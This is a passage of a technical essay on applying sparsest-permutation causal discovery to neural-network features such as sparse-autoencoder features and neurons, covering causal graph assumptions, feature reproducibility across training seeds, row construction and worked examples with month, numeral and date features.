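# Sparsest-Permutation Causal Discovery on Neural Network Activations

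## Causal graphs, activations and features

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics that tries to work out from data which variables influence which others. *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations* (Raskutti and Uhler, 2013) proposes one method, sparsest-permutation causal discovery (SP), for ordinary random variables. The variables of interest here are features of a neural network. A feature is a number read inside the network that ideally tracks a single concept. The data form a table with one row per input, such as a sentence given to a language model, and one column per feature. The practical question is whether an algorithm can use this table to draw the causal arrows between features correctly, without intervening on the network.

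### From activations to features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the previous layer's numbers to compute a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use because it takes little compute to run, has 12 layers and passes 768 numbers per token from one layer to the next.

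The individual numbers, or neurons, make poor columns for the table because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and an arrow between two such neurons would be hard to interpret. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a single number, computed from the activations, that should track one concept, such as the presence of a month name. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature more loosely, as any subspace of the model's representation, and treat its meaning as a separate question that needs its own evidence. Labels under the narrower definition also need evidence, because each is a hypothesis about what its column tracks.

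Many of these features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first. An SAE has a large dictionary of directions v_1, v_2 and so on, and it expresses an activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x = f_1(x) v_1 + f_2(x) v_2 + … + b + error(x)

The weights f_i(x) are the features, and nearly all of them are zero on any one token. The vector b is a constant, and the error is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalises both the error and the total weight, and the penalty on total weight pushes most of the weights to zero. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports an error of 1–15% of the variance of the activations in Pythia-70M, a small research model. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) lists SAEs with about 32,000 features for GPT-2,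 whose activation vectors have 768 numbers, and about 16,000 features for a Gemma model, whose vectors have 2,304. In the Gemma SAEs, an average of 59 to 141 features are active per token, depending on the layer.

In practice, a table of feature activations can be very wide. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran 8,551 sentences through GPT-2 small and averaged each feature over the tokens of a sentence, which gave each layer a table with one row per sentence and 32,768 columns. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) kept only the 64 most frequently active features of a small SAE, with 300 rows per dataset.

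### Three features and the graphs over them

In a hypothetical example, a language model has three features. M responds to month names, N to numerals and D to calendar dates. Each feature's value is measured relative to its average over the inputs.

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) over these features is a set of arrows between them that never lead from a feature back to itself. If an arrow runs from M to D, M is a parent of D. Because there are no loops, one can always list the features so that every arrow points from an earlier one to a later one, and SP relies on this.

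One plausible DAG is M → D ← N, in which month names and numerals both feed the date feature. To calculate with such a picture, statisticians attach an equation to each variable. In a linear structural equation model (linear SEM), each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus an error that is independent of all other errors. Oh, Oh and Park (2026), in *Relaxed Sparsest-Permutation Formulation for Causal Discovery at Scale*, write the whole system as

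X = BX + e

where X stacks the variables, B holds the weights and e holds the errors. An entry of B is nonzero exactly where the graph has an arrow. With weights of 1, the date example becomes M = e_M, N = e_N and D = M + N + e_D. Independence of the errors is a strong demand. If some feature missing from the table drives both M and N, their errors share its influence and the model is wrong.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among inputs with the same value of the third, knowing one does not help predict the other. The date feature D is a collider, meaning that two arrows run into it, here from the month feature M and the numeral feature N. M and N are independent over all inputs but dependent among inputs with the same value of D. If D is high and the month feature is inactive, the numeral feature is probably strong, since something must account for D. With error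 variances of 1, the correlation between M and N is 0 over all inputs and −0.5 at a fixed D.

Reversing the right-hand arrow in M → D ← N gives the chain M → D → N, where the correlations show the opposite pattern. With D = M + e_D and N = D + e_N, the correlation between M and N is 0.58 over all inputs and zero at a fixed D, because M affects N only through D.

The Markov condition generalises the chain to any DAG. A distribution satisfies it for a given DAG if each variable, given its parents, is independent of all other variables that can't be reached from it by following the arrows. Every independence that the graph implies then holds in the distribution. A linear SEM always satisfies the condition for its own graph.

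Distributional faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the graph implies every independence in the data distribution. It can fail when influences cancel. For example, if the chain also had a direct arrow from M to N with weight −1, then N = D − M + e_N. The route through D would raise N by exactly as much as the direct arrow lowers it, so M and N would be independent even though M influences N in two ways. Raskutti and Uhler call the assumption restrictive because it is very sensitive to errors in testing for independence, and because influences have many chances to cancel in graphs where several routes join the same two variables.

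Even when both conditions hold, the data may not determine the direction of the arrows. The chain M → D → N, the reversed chain M ← D ← N and the fork M ← D → N all imply the same single conditional independence, that of M and N given D. DAGs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class, and no independence test can distinguish between members of a class. The collider is the only member of its class. The table below gives numbers for one linear SEM per graph, with weights chosen so that the two chains and the fork have identical covariances.

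| Graph | Correlation of M and N, all inputs | Correlation of M and N, fixed D | Average change in N if one raises M by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M → D → N | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |
| M ← D ← N | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| M ← D → N | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| M → D ← N | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

### What a graph adds to a table of correlations

We want a causal graph because, together with its weights, it lets us predict the intervention effects in the last column. Intervening on a feature means setting it to a chosen value during the network's computation and recording what changes. Marks and colleagues do this with pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They run the model on the singular version, replace one internal value with the value from the plural version, and measure how far the model's preference moves from "is" towards "are". A correlation of 0.58 is not enough to predict the effect, because in the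 table it occurs with an effect of 1 in one graph and no effect in two others.

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual claims about a single case. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the next. For example, activations at some layer may predict whether a model will refuse a request, but this does not show that the layer helps produce the refusal.

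For SAE features the gap between these rungs is large. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) fitted linear probes, regressing the model's output on a feature's activation, for four pairs of model and SAE. They then ablated single features by setting them to zero. Among ablations that had any effect, the probes predicted the right direction in only 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which require the network itself and not just the table, were right in 91–97%. (The probes probably fall below 50% partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there.) One of their examples, which they picked after the fact, uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an observational score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish",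 while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

Better statistics would not close the gap. Guo and colleagues prove that two response functions can agree on every natural input but react differently to an edit that pushes the activations in a direction in which natural inputs never vary, so no statistic of the table can distinguish them. Their result is about a feature's effect on the model's output, whereas SP infers arrows between features, but I see no reason why it wouldn't apply to the arrows too.

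Anyone who uses SP to predict the effect of an intervention has to assume that the fitted equations still hold when a feature is set to a value that natural inputs would not produce.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Interpretability researchers use the word "faithfulness" for something else. They propose a circuit, a subgraph of the network that is supposed to carry out some task, and ask how well it reproduces the network's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. Marks and colleagues compute this as

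(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the average performance with only the named part left intact. A score of 1 means that the circuit accounts for all of the performance. One of their circuits for subject–verb agreement, with 86 nodes, scored 0.21.

We call this quantity circuit faithfulness. It is a matter of degree, and measuring it requires interventions. Distributional faithfulness either holds or fails for a given graph and probability distribution, and its definition involves no interventions. Neither implies the other. For example, if the chain with the cancelling arrow were a network's whole computation, it would have a circuit faithfulness of 1 but violate distributional faithfulness.

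### The case for the sparsest permutation, and the doubt

For each ordering of the features, SP draws an arrow from an earlier feature to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other features that precede the later one. It then keeps the ordering whose graph has the fewest arrows.

SP needs a weaker assumption than distributional faithfulness. Raskutti and Uhler proved that, with perfect knowledge of the independences, SP finds the right Markov equivalence class exactly when every DAG outside that class that satisfies the Markov condition has more arrows than the true one. They call this the sparsest Markov representation (SMR) assumption. The weaker assumption helps in a neural network, where influence can travel between two features along many parallel routes. But the cancelling example above still violates it. The true graph there has three arrows, while the collider M → D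 ← N satisfies the Markov condition with two, so SP would return the collider.

In principle, SP needs only a test of conditional independence, but its usual form works from covariances and assumes a linear SEM with independent errors. Yin and colleagues, who fit linear equations to activations, acknowledge that this assumption fits poorly. The same prompt always produces the same activations, so the "error" in an equation is the part of a nonlinear computation that a linear formula misses, and it may depend on the parents. Some influences also bypass the chosen features. Yin and colleagues treat their equations as a convenient summary and claim no guarantee of recovering the true graph.

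Nonlinearity can make causal discovery much less accurate on ordinary benchmarks. *FoundCause* (2026) reports F1 scores for GRaSP, a faster descendant of SP. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and spurious arrows. Between the standard and nonlinear versions of the Asia benchmark, the score dropped from 0.842 to 0.571, and for Child it dropped from 0.540 to 0.216. On the Sachs benchmark, however, it rose from 0.387 on the observational data to 0.550 on the nonlinear version.

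Nobody appears to have published a study that runs SP, GRaSP or BOSS (another fast search over orderings) on the features of a neural network. Eight differently worded searches in December 2026 found none. The evidence therefore has to come from theory, small worked cases and related methods.

The closest work is by Meherab and colleagues, who fitted a linear SEM to their 64 features and obtained a DAG. They used DAGMA, which adjusts all the weights together and penalises loops instead of comparing orderings. Yin and colleagues take the order of the features from the order of the layers, so they don't search for one. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 2*, describes a linear SEM in which features influence other features at the same token and at later tokens. A post titled *Preliminary Results on Building Graphs from SAEs* links features of the model Gemma 2 27B by conditional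 dependence, without arrows. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) infers an ordering and applies its method to language-model output, but it finds the ordering by looking for independent noise terms instead of counting arrows.

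## Choosing the features and saying what an arrow means

Before running SP, a researcher has to decide which features become columns, what counts as a row, and what an arrow between two columns means. These choices partly determine the answer. For instance, if every column comes from the same activation vector, no arrow can mean that one feature helps compute another, however well the algorithm works.

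### Do SAE features survive retraining?

SAE training starts from random weights. If a second run from different random weights produces a different dictionary, a causal graph over the first dictionary partly reflects the weights that run happened to start from.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both directions matched those of the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features per SAE, 42% were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about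 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

A larger study on GPT-2, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), found less instability. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 and called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a close match, and unstable if at most 5% did. With a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest features on each token (here 64), 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, which is the number to compare with 42% and 30%. Part of the gap may come from the matching rule, which uses only decoder directions.

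The type of SAE matters a good deal:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the feature activations | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained at several values of k at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

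The most reproducible dictionary also reconstructs the activations worst. Longer training doesn't eliminate unstable features, since their share levels off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features matter less to the network. They are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often respond to punctuation or word fragments. Masking unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than masking stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues masked four times as many. But the unstable features are not noise, because as a group they span nearly the same subspace in every run, although the axes within it differ between seeds.

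The choice of axes can change the graph that causal discovery finds, even when the network stays the same. As a linear example, suppose that u and v are independent Gaussian features with equal variance and that w = u + e. The sparsest graph has one arrow, between u and w. Another seed might instead produce the features a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2. These are also independent of each other, but w = (a + b)/√2 + e, so the sparsest graph now has two arrows, a → w ← b.

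A readable label doesn't show that a feature is stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865), but its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable across seeds, but automatic descriptions of them could score highly.

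*Understanding Language Models 2* therefore recommends checking that features are consistent across runs before looking for structure among them. The obvious way is to train several SAEs and keep the features that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the most reproducible features from many runs into a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

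### Features that do nothing

A reproducible feature may still be a bad column, because it may be inactive when its concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this in a toy network that squeezes 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Researchers usually count a feature as recovered if some SAE decoder direction is close enough to it, here with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. A well-trained SAE recovered all 22 by that test, but for 2 of them (9%) the matching SAE feature was never active in 500 samples that contained the concept. The same was true of 3 of 18 (17%) in a deliberately degraded SAE.

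Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, "up to 77%", for the degraded SAE. That figure comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of 22 matched pairs. Most of those pairs probably fell below the 0.90 threshold, since only about 11% of features passed it in that configuration. For a published GPT-2 SAE, Bal tried 83 concepts, recovered 7, and found 1 of those 7 inert, which is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

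The two failures in the good SAE occur because the toy network stores some pairs of features as opposite directions on one axis, and the SAE learns only one feature for that axis. This feature is active only on the positive side, so its column tracks one concept of the pair and is zero whenever only the other is present, even though both concepts match the feature almost perfectly. In a table for SP, a column labeled with the second concept would therefore fail to measure it.

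A feature can also track its concept correctly without the network using it. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small two-block transformers on artificial grammars. One SAE feature was active exactly when an arithmetic expression needed one more term. They clamped it to its maximum, to zero and to minus its maximum, and the network still produced the right number of terms in every example they give. Clamping a feature that tracked adjectives also had essentially no effect.

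*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives two reasons why a negative result from removing one feature can understate that feature's role. Other features may carry part of the same information, and the network may recover it from another token. Menon and colleagues clamp the feature at every token, which makes the second explanation unlikely but doesn't rule out the first. Neither explanation applies to Bal's failures, because the feature was never active in those cases.

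The answer can even depend on who trained the SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that respond to a single word. This significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. With LlamaScope SAEs, though, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time. Cho and colleagues suspect that the training recipe explains the difference, since changing only the activation function did not account for it.

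### Neurons and transcoder features

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The neurons are the MLP's hidden units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Neurons are part of the network itself, so using them as features doesn't require training a second network, and the features don't depend on an SAE's random seed.

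Researchers had largely given up on using individual neurons as features because a single neuron often responds to unrelated concepts. Several groups reconsidered neurons in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the MLP's outputs, where the contributions of all the neurons are already mixed. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs. With a better method of scoring each neuron's importance, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the behaviour. Neuron circuits were then about as sparse as circuits built from SAE features.

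Other evidence concerns whether neurons are readable:

- Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers as a working hypothesis that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with different jobs on its positive and negative sides may need two columns.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those MLPs raised the loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is an easy contrast.
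- The companion to Shone and Dunlap's piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), looks at what neurons add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, while the automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

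The "John" neuron matters for labelling a graph because a feature's label can describe either what activates the feature or what it adds. The first kind of label fits the arrows into the feature, and the second fits the arrows out of it. If the two labels differ, the table should record both.

The main difficulty with neurons is their number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The paper also found that the model used by Tigges and colleagues keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the count includes an MLP that every token passes through. No search over orderings can handle so many neurons. Researchers first have to select the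 neurons for a task, as Arora and colleagues did, and causal discovery then works only on the selected neurons.

A transcoder is a compromise between the two. Like an SAE, it is a trained network with a large, sparse dictionary, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each transcoder feature therefore represents part of the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE feature represents the activations at one point in the network. This makes transcoder features natural variables for a graph of computation. They are still learned, so they need the same checks for reproducibility and inertness as SAE features.

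For a first attempt at SP, a small set of neurons from a known circuit seems the safer choice. SAE features make sense when no neurons cleanly represent the concepts of interest, provided the features reappear across seeds.

### What counts as a row

The simplest choice is one row per token. This gives many rows, but tokens from the same sentence resemble each other, and standard independence tests assume that rows are independent. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 sentences of 20 tokens and two unrelated features, each with a correlation of 0.5 between its values at any two tokens of the same sentence. The variance of the two features' sample correlation is then 1 + 19 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5.75 times as large as it would be with independent rows, so the 20,000 rows estimate the correlation about as precisely as 3,500 independent rows would. A test designed to reject 5% of true independences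 would reject about 41% of them, and SP would add extra arrows as a result.

Taking one position per prompt, usually the last token, avoids this if the prompts are unrelated. Prompts built from one template are related, and they also hold most concepts constant, so any dependence between those concepts and others can't be detected. Using only the last token also misses features that are active only earlier in the prompt.

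Yin and colleagues averaged each feature over the tokens of a sentence. This again gives independent rows if the sentences come from different documents, but it can completely change the dependences between columns. Suppose that every sentence has ten tokens and half of all sentences contain a date, which consists of one month name and one numeral. The month feature M and the numeral feature N are each 1 on their own token and 0 elsewhere. Their correlation is −0.05 across tokens, because they are never active together, but exactly 1 across sentence averages.

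Averaging over tokens preserves a relation between features if it is linear at each token with the same weights throughout, but not if it involves a threshold. Suppose a date feature is active only where M exceeds 1.5. A sentence with M values of 0 and 2 activates it and a sentence with values of 1 and 1 does not, yet both have an average M of 1. In the averaged table, the date feature would vary for no visible reason.

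Averaging also discards the order of the tokens, but it doesn't by itself discard the order of the layers. When a network reads a fixed text, a feature at layer 8 cannot affect one at layer 5, at any token. If the model is generating the text, however, a feature at layer 8 can affect one at layer 5 at a later token, because each token the model produces depends on its last layer and is then fed into its first.

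### Two things an arrow can mean

An arrow from the month feature M to the date feature D could be a computational arrow, meaning that the network uses M to compute D, either directly or through activations outside the table. Setting M to another value while the network runs would then change D.

An arrow could also be a claim about the text the network reads. A textual arrow means that the presence of one concept in a text influences the presence of another. Testing it requires changing the text or the process that wrote it. Setting M to zero inside the network would not test it, because a sentence that contains "14 March" would still contain "March".

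Both kinds of dependence appear in the same table, and SP can't separate them. *Understanding Language Models 2* describes a fitted model with links between month features and full-date features at a single token, and links from features such as "Japanese" to the nouns that commonly follow. The second kind of link would appear even in a network that processed every token in isolation, because writers put those words together, so it isn't evidence that the network carries information from one word to the next.

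### Features of the same vector don't compute one another

For features from a single activation vector, one can rule out computational arrows without any data. Arora and colleagues write the residual stream after layer i as

r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

where a_i is the output of the attention block and m_i that of the MLP. An SAE then computes its k-th feature as

f_k = g(w_k · (r_i − b) + c_k)

where w_k is the encoder direction, b and c_k are constants, and g sets negative values to zero. The argument runs as follows.

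1. The network finishes computing r_i before the SAE computes any feature from it.
2. The formula for f_1 contains r_i and fixed weights, but not f_2. The formula for f_2 likewise doesn't contain f_1.
3. If one replaces the value of f_1 and leaves r_i alone, f_2 keeps its value, and the same holds the other way round. There is no computational arrow in either direction.
4. The two features can still be strongly correlated, because r_i depends on the input and on earlier activations, which affect both. The word "March" can raise M and D together.

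SP will still draw arrows between features from one vector. Suppose three such features each equal a common upstream quantity plus an independent error, where the quantity and the errors all have variance 1. Each pair of features has a correlation of 0.5, or 1/3 after controlling for the third feature. All six orderings therefore give three arrows, although there should be no computational arrows. The common cause is always missing from the table in this setting, unless someone adds earlier activations as columns. A later section covers missing causes more generally.

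The argument also covers neurons, since all the neurons of an MLP take the same vector as input and none takes another's output. It covers features of the same layer at different tokens too. Attention in each layer uses earlier tokens' activations from the previous layer, so a layer-5 feature at one token plays no part in computing a layer-5 feature at the next. The argument does not cover a feature of the attention output and a neuron in the same layer, because the MLP runs after the attention block and the feature can help to compute the neuron's activation.

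Two effects can be mistaken for causal links between features in the language model. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest feature values, so a large value for one feature can push another to zero. This link is real, but it is in the SAE rather than the language model. The second effect appears when a researcher raises f_1 by adding 2v_1 to the activation vector, where v_1 is its decoder direction, and then runs the SAE again. The input to g for f_2 changes by 2(w_2 · v_1), which is 0.6 if the overlap w_2 · v_1 is 0.3. No part of the language model has run between the two readings, so the change reflects only the overlap between two directions in the SAE.

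The features in the graph by Meherab and colleagues all come from one layer, so its arrows can't show steps of the network's computation, though they may summarise which concepts occur together.

### When the order really is unknown

If the features come from different layers and the input text is fixed, any computational arrow runs from the earlier layer to the later one. This leaves SP little to discover about order, and a later section uses the layers as a constraint. Searching over orderings is worthwhile in four situations.

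Combining a concept's features from different layers into one column can create a cycle, which no DAG can represent. Suppose a month concept has features at layers 3 and 7, and a date concept has one at layer 5. The layer 3 month feature can influence the date feature, which can influence the layer 7 month feature. If one column combines both month features, month and date influence each other. Using a separate column for each month feature avoids the cycle.

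Averaging activations over layers removes the order of the layers. Averaging over tokens that the model wrote itself lets influence run both ways between features, because a late-layer feature at one token can affect an early-layer feature at the next.

Looped networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly. A feature of that block takes a new value on each pass, and two features can influence each other across passes. Labelling each value with its pass gives the values a known order, which averaging over passes would hide.

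**Textual arrows.** The order of words in a text doesn't settle their causal order, because a writer may well have chosen "garden" before deciding to put "Japanese" in front of it.

| Where the features come from | Computational arrow possible? | Order known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| One activation vector | No | There is nothing to order |
| Different layers, fixed text | Yes, from earlier to later | Yes |
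| Concepts merged across layers | Yes, possibly both ways | No |
| Averages over text the model wrote | Yes, possibly both ways | No |
| Looped network, passes merged | Yes, possibly both ways | No |

In the last three rows the order is unknown, but SP assumes that the graph has no loops. It can recover the right graph only if influence between the merged columns runs one way.

### A checklist before fitting

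- **Source of each column:** model, layer, position within the layer, and for an SAE or transcoder its type and seed.
- **Reproducibility:** the share of other training runs in which each trained feature reappears, and the cutoff for keeping it.
- **Activity:** how often each feature is active when its concept is present.
- **Selection:** how many features were available, how many remain, and the rule that chose them.
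- **Rows:** what one row is, and which rows share a sentence, a document or a template.
- **Meaning:** whether an arrow is computational or textual, and which intervention would prove it wrong.
- **Order:** which pairs can't have a computational arrow, which pairs the layers already order, and which pairs are left for SP.

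## How an ordering yields a graph, and why the sparsest is chosen

If a researcher knows an order of the features in which every arrow points forward, finding the arrows takes only one independence test per pair. SP doesn't require knowing the order, because it tries every ordering. We first assume that we know exactly which independences hold, as we would with unlimited rows.

### The algorithm

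SP draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other variables that precede the later one. Raskutti and Uhler apply this rule to every ordering and return every graph with the fewest arrows.

In the ordering M, D, N, for example, the test for M and D conditions on nothing, because no other variable precedes D. The test for M and N conditions on D, and the test for D and N conditions on M. A pair's test does not condition on variables that come after both members of the pair.

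SP outputs a set of graphs. If they all belong to one Markov equivalence class, that class is the answer. If they come from several classes, Raskutti and Uhler count the run as a failure, although a user could still inspect the candidates.

Eight variables have 40,320 orderings, but these share most of their tests. Each of the 28 pairs has 64 possible conditioning sets, which makes 1,792 different tests. Going through the orderings takes the most computation, and the next section covers faster searches that avoid trying them all.

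### Two graphs, six orderings

Take the date collider and the date chain again, with all weights and error variances equal to 1.

| Ordering | Collider M → D ← N | Arrows | Chain M → D → N | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, N, D | M → D, N → D | 2 | M → N, M → D, N → D | 3 |
| N, M, D | M → D, N → D | 2 | N → M, M → D, N → D | 3 |
| M, D, N | M → D, M → N, D → N | 3 | M → D, D → N | 2 |
| N, D, M | N → D, N → M, D → M | 3 | N → D, D → M | 2 |
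| D, M, N | D → M, D → N, M → N | 3 | D → M, D → N | 2 |
| D, N, M | D → M, D → N, N → M | 3 | D → M, D → N | 2 |

In the collider, M and N are independent unless one conditions on D. The test for M and N leaves out D only in the two orderings where D comes last. In the other four, the test conditions on D, and the resulting correlation of −0.5 adds a third arrow. The two orderings with D last give the same two-arrow graph, which is the sparsest, so SP recovers the directions of both arrows from the table alone.

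In the chain, M and N are independent only given D, so the sparsest graphs now come from the orderings where D is not last. There are four of these, and each gives a graph with two arrows: the chain, the reversed chain, or the fork M ← D → N, which comes from two of the orderings. These three graphs make up the chain's equivalence class, so SP finds the right class but cannot determine which graph in it is the true one.

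Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, which are colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them. The chain and the fork have no v-structure, but M → D ← N has one.

Researchers usually draw the whole class as a single partly directed graph, called a CPDAG. Chen, Drton and Shojaie (2021), in *Definite Non-Ancestral Relations and Structure Learning*, explain that an arrow means the edge has the same direction in every member of the class, while a plain line means its direction varies between members. The collider keeps its arrows, while the chain becomes M — D — N. Plain lines are a limitation for anyone who wants to intervene, since the effect of raising M on N differs between members of the chain's class.

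The three features from a single activation vector in the previous section are a more extreme case. All six orderings gave three arrows. The six graphs are equivalent because none implies any independence, so SP would return a triangle of plain lines.

### Why the fewest arrows?

The Markov condition alone isn't enough to choose a graph. A complete graph, which connects every pair of variables, implies no independences, so it satisfies the condition for any data. Leaving arrows out requires some other justification.

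*The Frugal Inference of Causal Relations* (Forster, Raskutti and colleagues, 2018) argues for the sparsest graph because it is the most informative. One can build any DAG from a complete graph by removing arrows one at a time. Each removal adds exactly one "basic" independence, and every other independence that the final graph implies follows from the basic ones. For instance, removing M → N from a complete graph over the ordering M, D, N adds the independence of M and N given D. A graph with fewer arrows therefore implies more basic independences that the data could contradict.

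This is a good reason to test the sparsest graph first, but an informative graph can be wrong. Whether the sparsest graph is also the true one depends on the SMR assumption, which rules out any rival from another class that satisfies the Markov condition with as few arrows. Raskutti and Uhler give a short proof that SP returns the true class if and only if SMR holds:

1. Every ordering yields a graph that satisfies the Markov condition, and removing any arrow from that graph would break the condition.
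2. An ordering that agrees with the true graph yields no more arrows than the true graph has. If the true graph has no arrow between two variables, the other variables that precede the later one make the two independent, so SP draws nothing there.
3. The sparsest graph therefore has at most as many arrows as the true one. If SMR holds, only members of the true class satisfy the Markov condition with so few arrows, so the winner is one of them.
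4. If SMR fails, some graph outside the true class satisfies the Markov condition with as few arrows or fewer. Take the sparsest such graph. Under an ordering that agrees with it, SP reproduces it, and so returns a wrong graph, either alone or next to the right one.

The first step assumes that the distribution is positive everywhere, meaning that no combination of values is impossible. In a linear SEM with Gaussian errors, this holds if every error has a variance above zero. The assumption is needed because each test justifies removing one arrow while holding all other predecessors fixed, but SP removes all such arrows together. Suppose that Y is independent of A given B, and independent of B given A. In a positive distribution, Y is then independent of A and B jointly, so both arrows can be removed. This reasoning fails if A and B are exact copies of each other, a problem that a later section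 covers with other violations of SMR.

Raskutti and Uhler say that no method based only on independences could do without SMR, because it would have no reason to prefer the true graph to a rival that is equally sparse or sparser. Their argument is more an appeal to simplicity than a proof. Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions*, call it a conjecture that no weaker assumption would suffice. Information from outside the table, such as the order of a network's layers, can supply a reason to prefer a denser graph.

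SMR involves only arrows and independences, so it doesn't require linear equations or continuous variables. *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025) uses the same assumption for binary variables, which might record whether a feature is active.

### An accidental independence

Many older methods rely on stronger assumptions than SMR. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line as soon as it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. It tries the empty set first, then single variables, then sets of two, and so on, using only variables still connected to one of the pair. It then uses the sets it found to identify v-structures, and directs further lines where only one direction remains possible.

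Because a single independence is enough to delete a line, an accidental one can remove a true arrow. Raskutti and Uhler compare SP with a condition called restricted faithfulness, which is a weaker form of distributional faithfulness and has two parts:

- **Adjacency:** two variables with an arrow between them are dependent whatever else one conditions on.
- **Orientation:** suppose that A and C are each connected to B but not to each other. If B is a collider between them, A and C are dependent given any set that contains B. If B isn't a collider, they are dependent given any set that leaves B out.

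Raskutti and Uhler prove that restricted faithfulness implies SMR, and show with a four-variable graph that SMR can hold without it. Forster and colleagues give this graph a story about the Nobel Prize. IQ influences which school a person attends, the school influences networking skills, and both IQ and skills help to win a prize:

IQ → school → skills → prize, and IQ → prize

To put numbers on it, treat all four as continuous scores with error variances of 1:

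- school = 0.5 × IQ + error
- skills = school + error
- prize = IQ + skills + error

The graph implies that IQ and skills are independent given school, and that school and prize are independent given IQ and skills. The weights also happen to make IQ and school independent given the prize score. IQ and school have a correlation of 0.45 across all people, but among people with the same prize score, a high IQ suggests weaker skills and hence a lower school score. With a weight of exactly 0.5, this effect cancels the direct influence of IQ on school.

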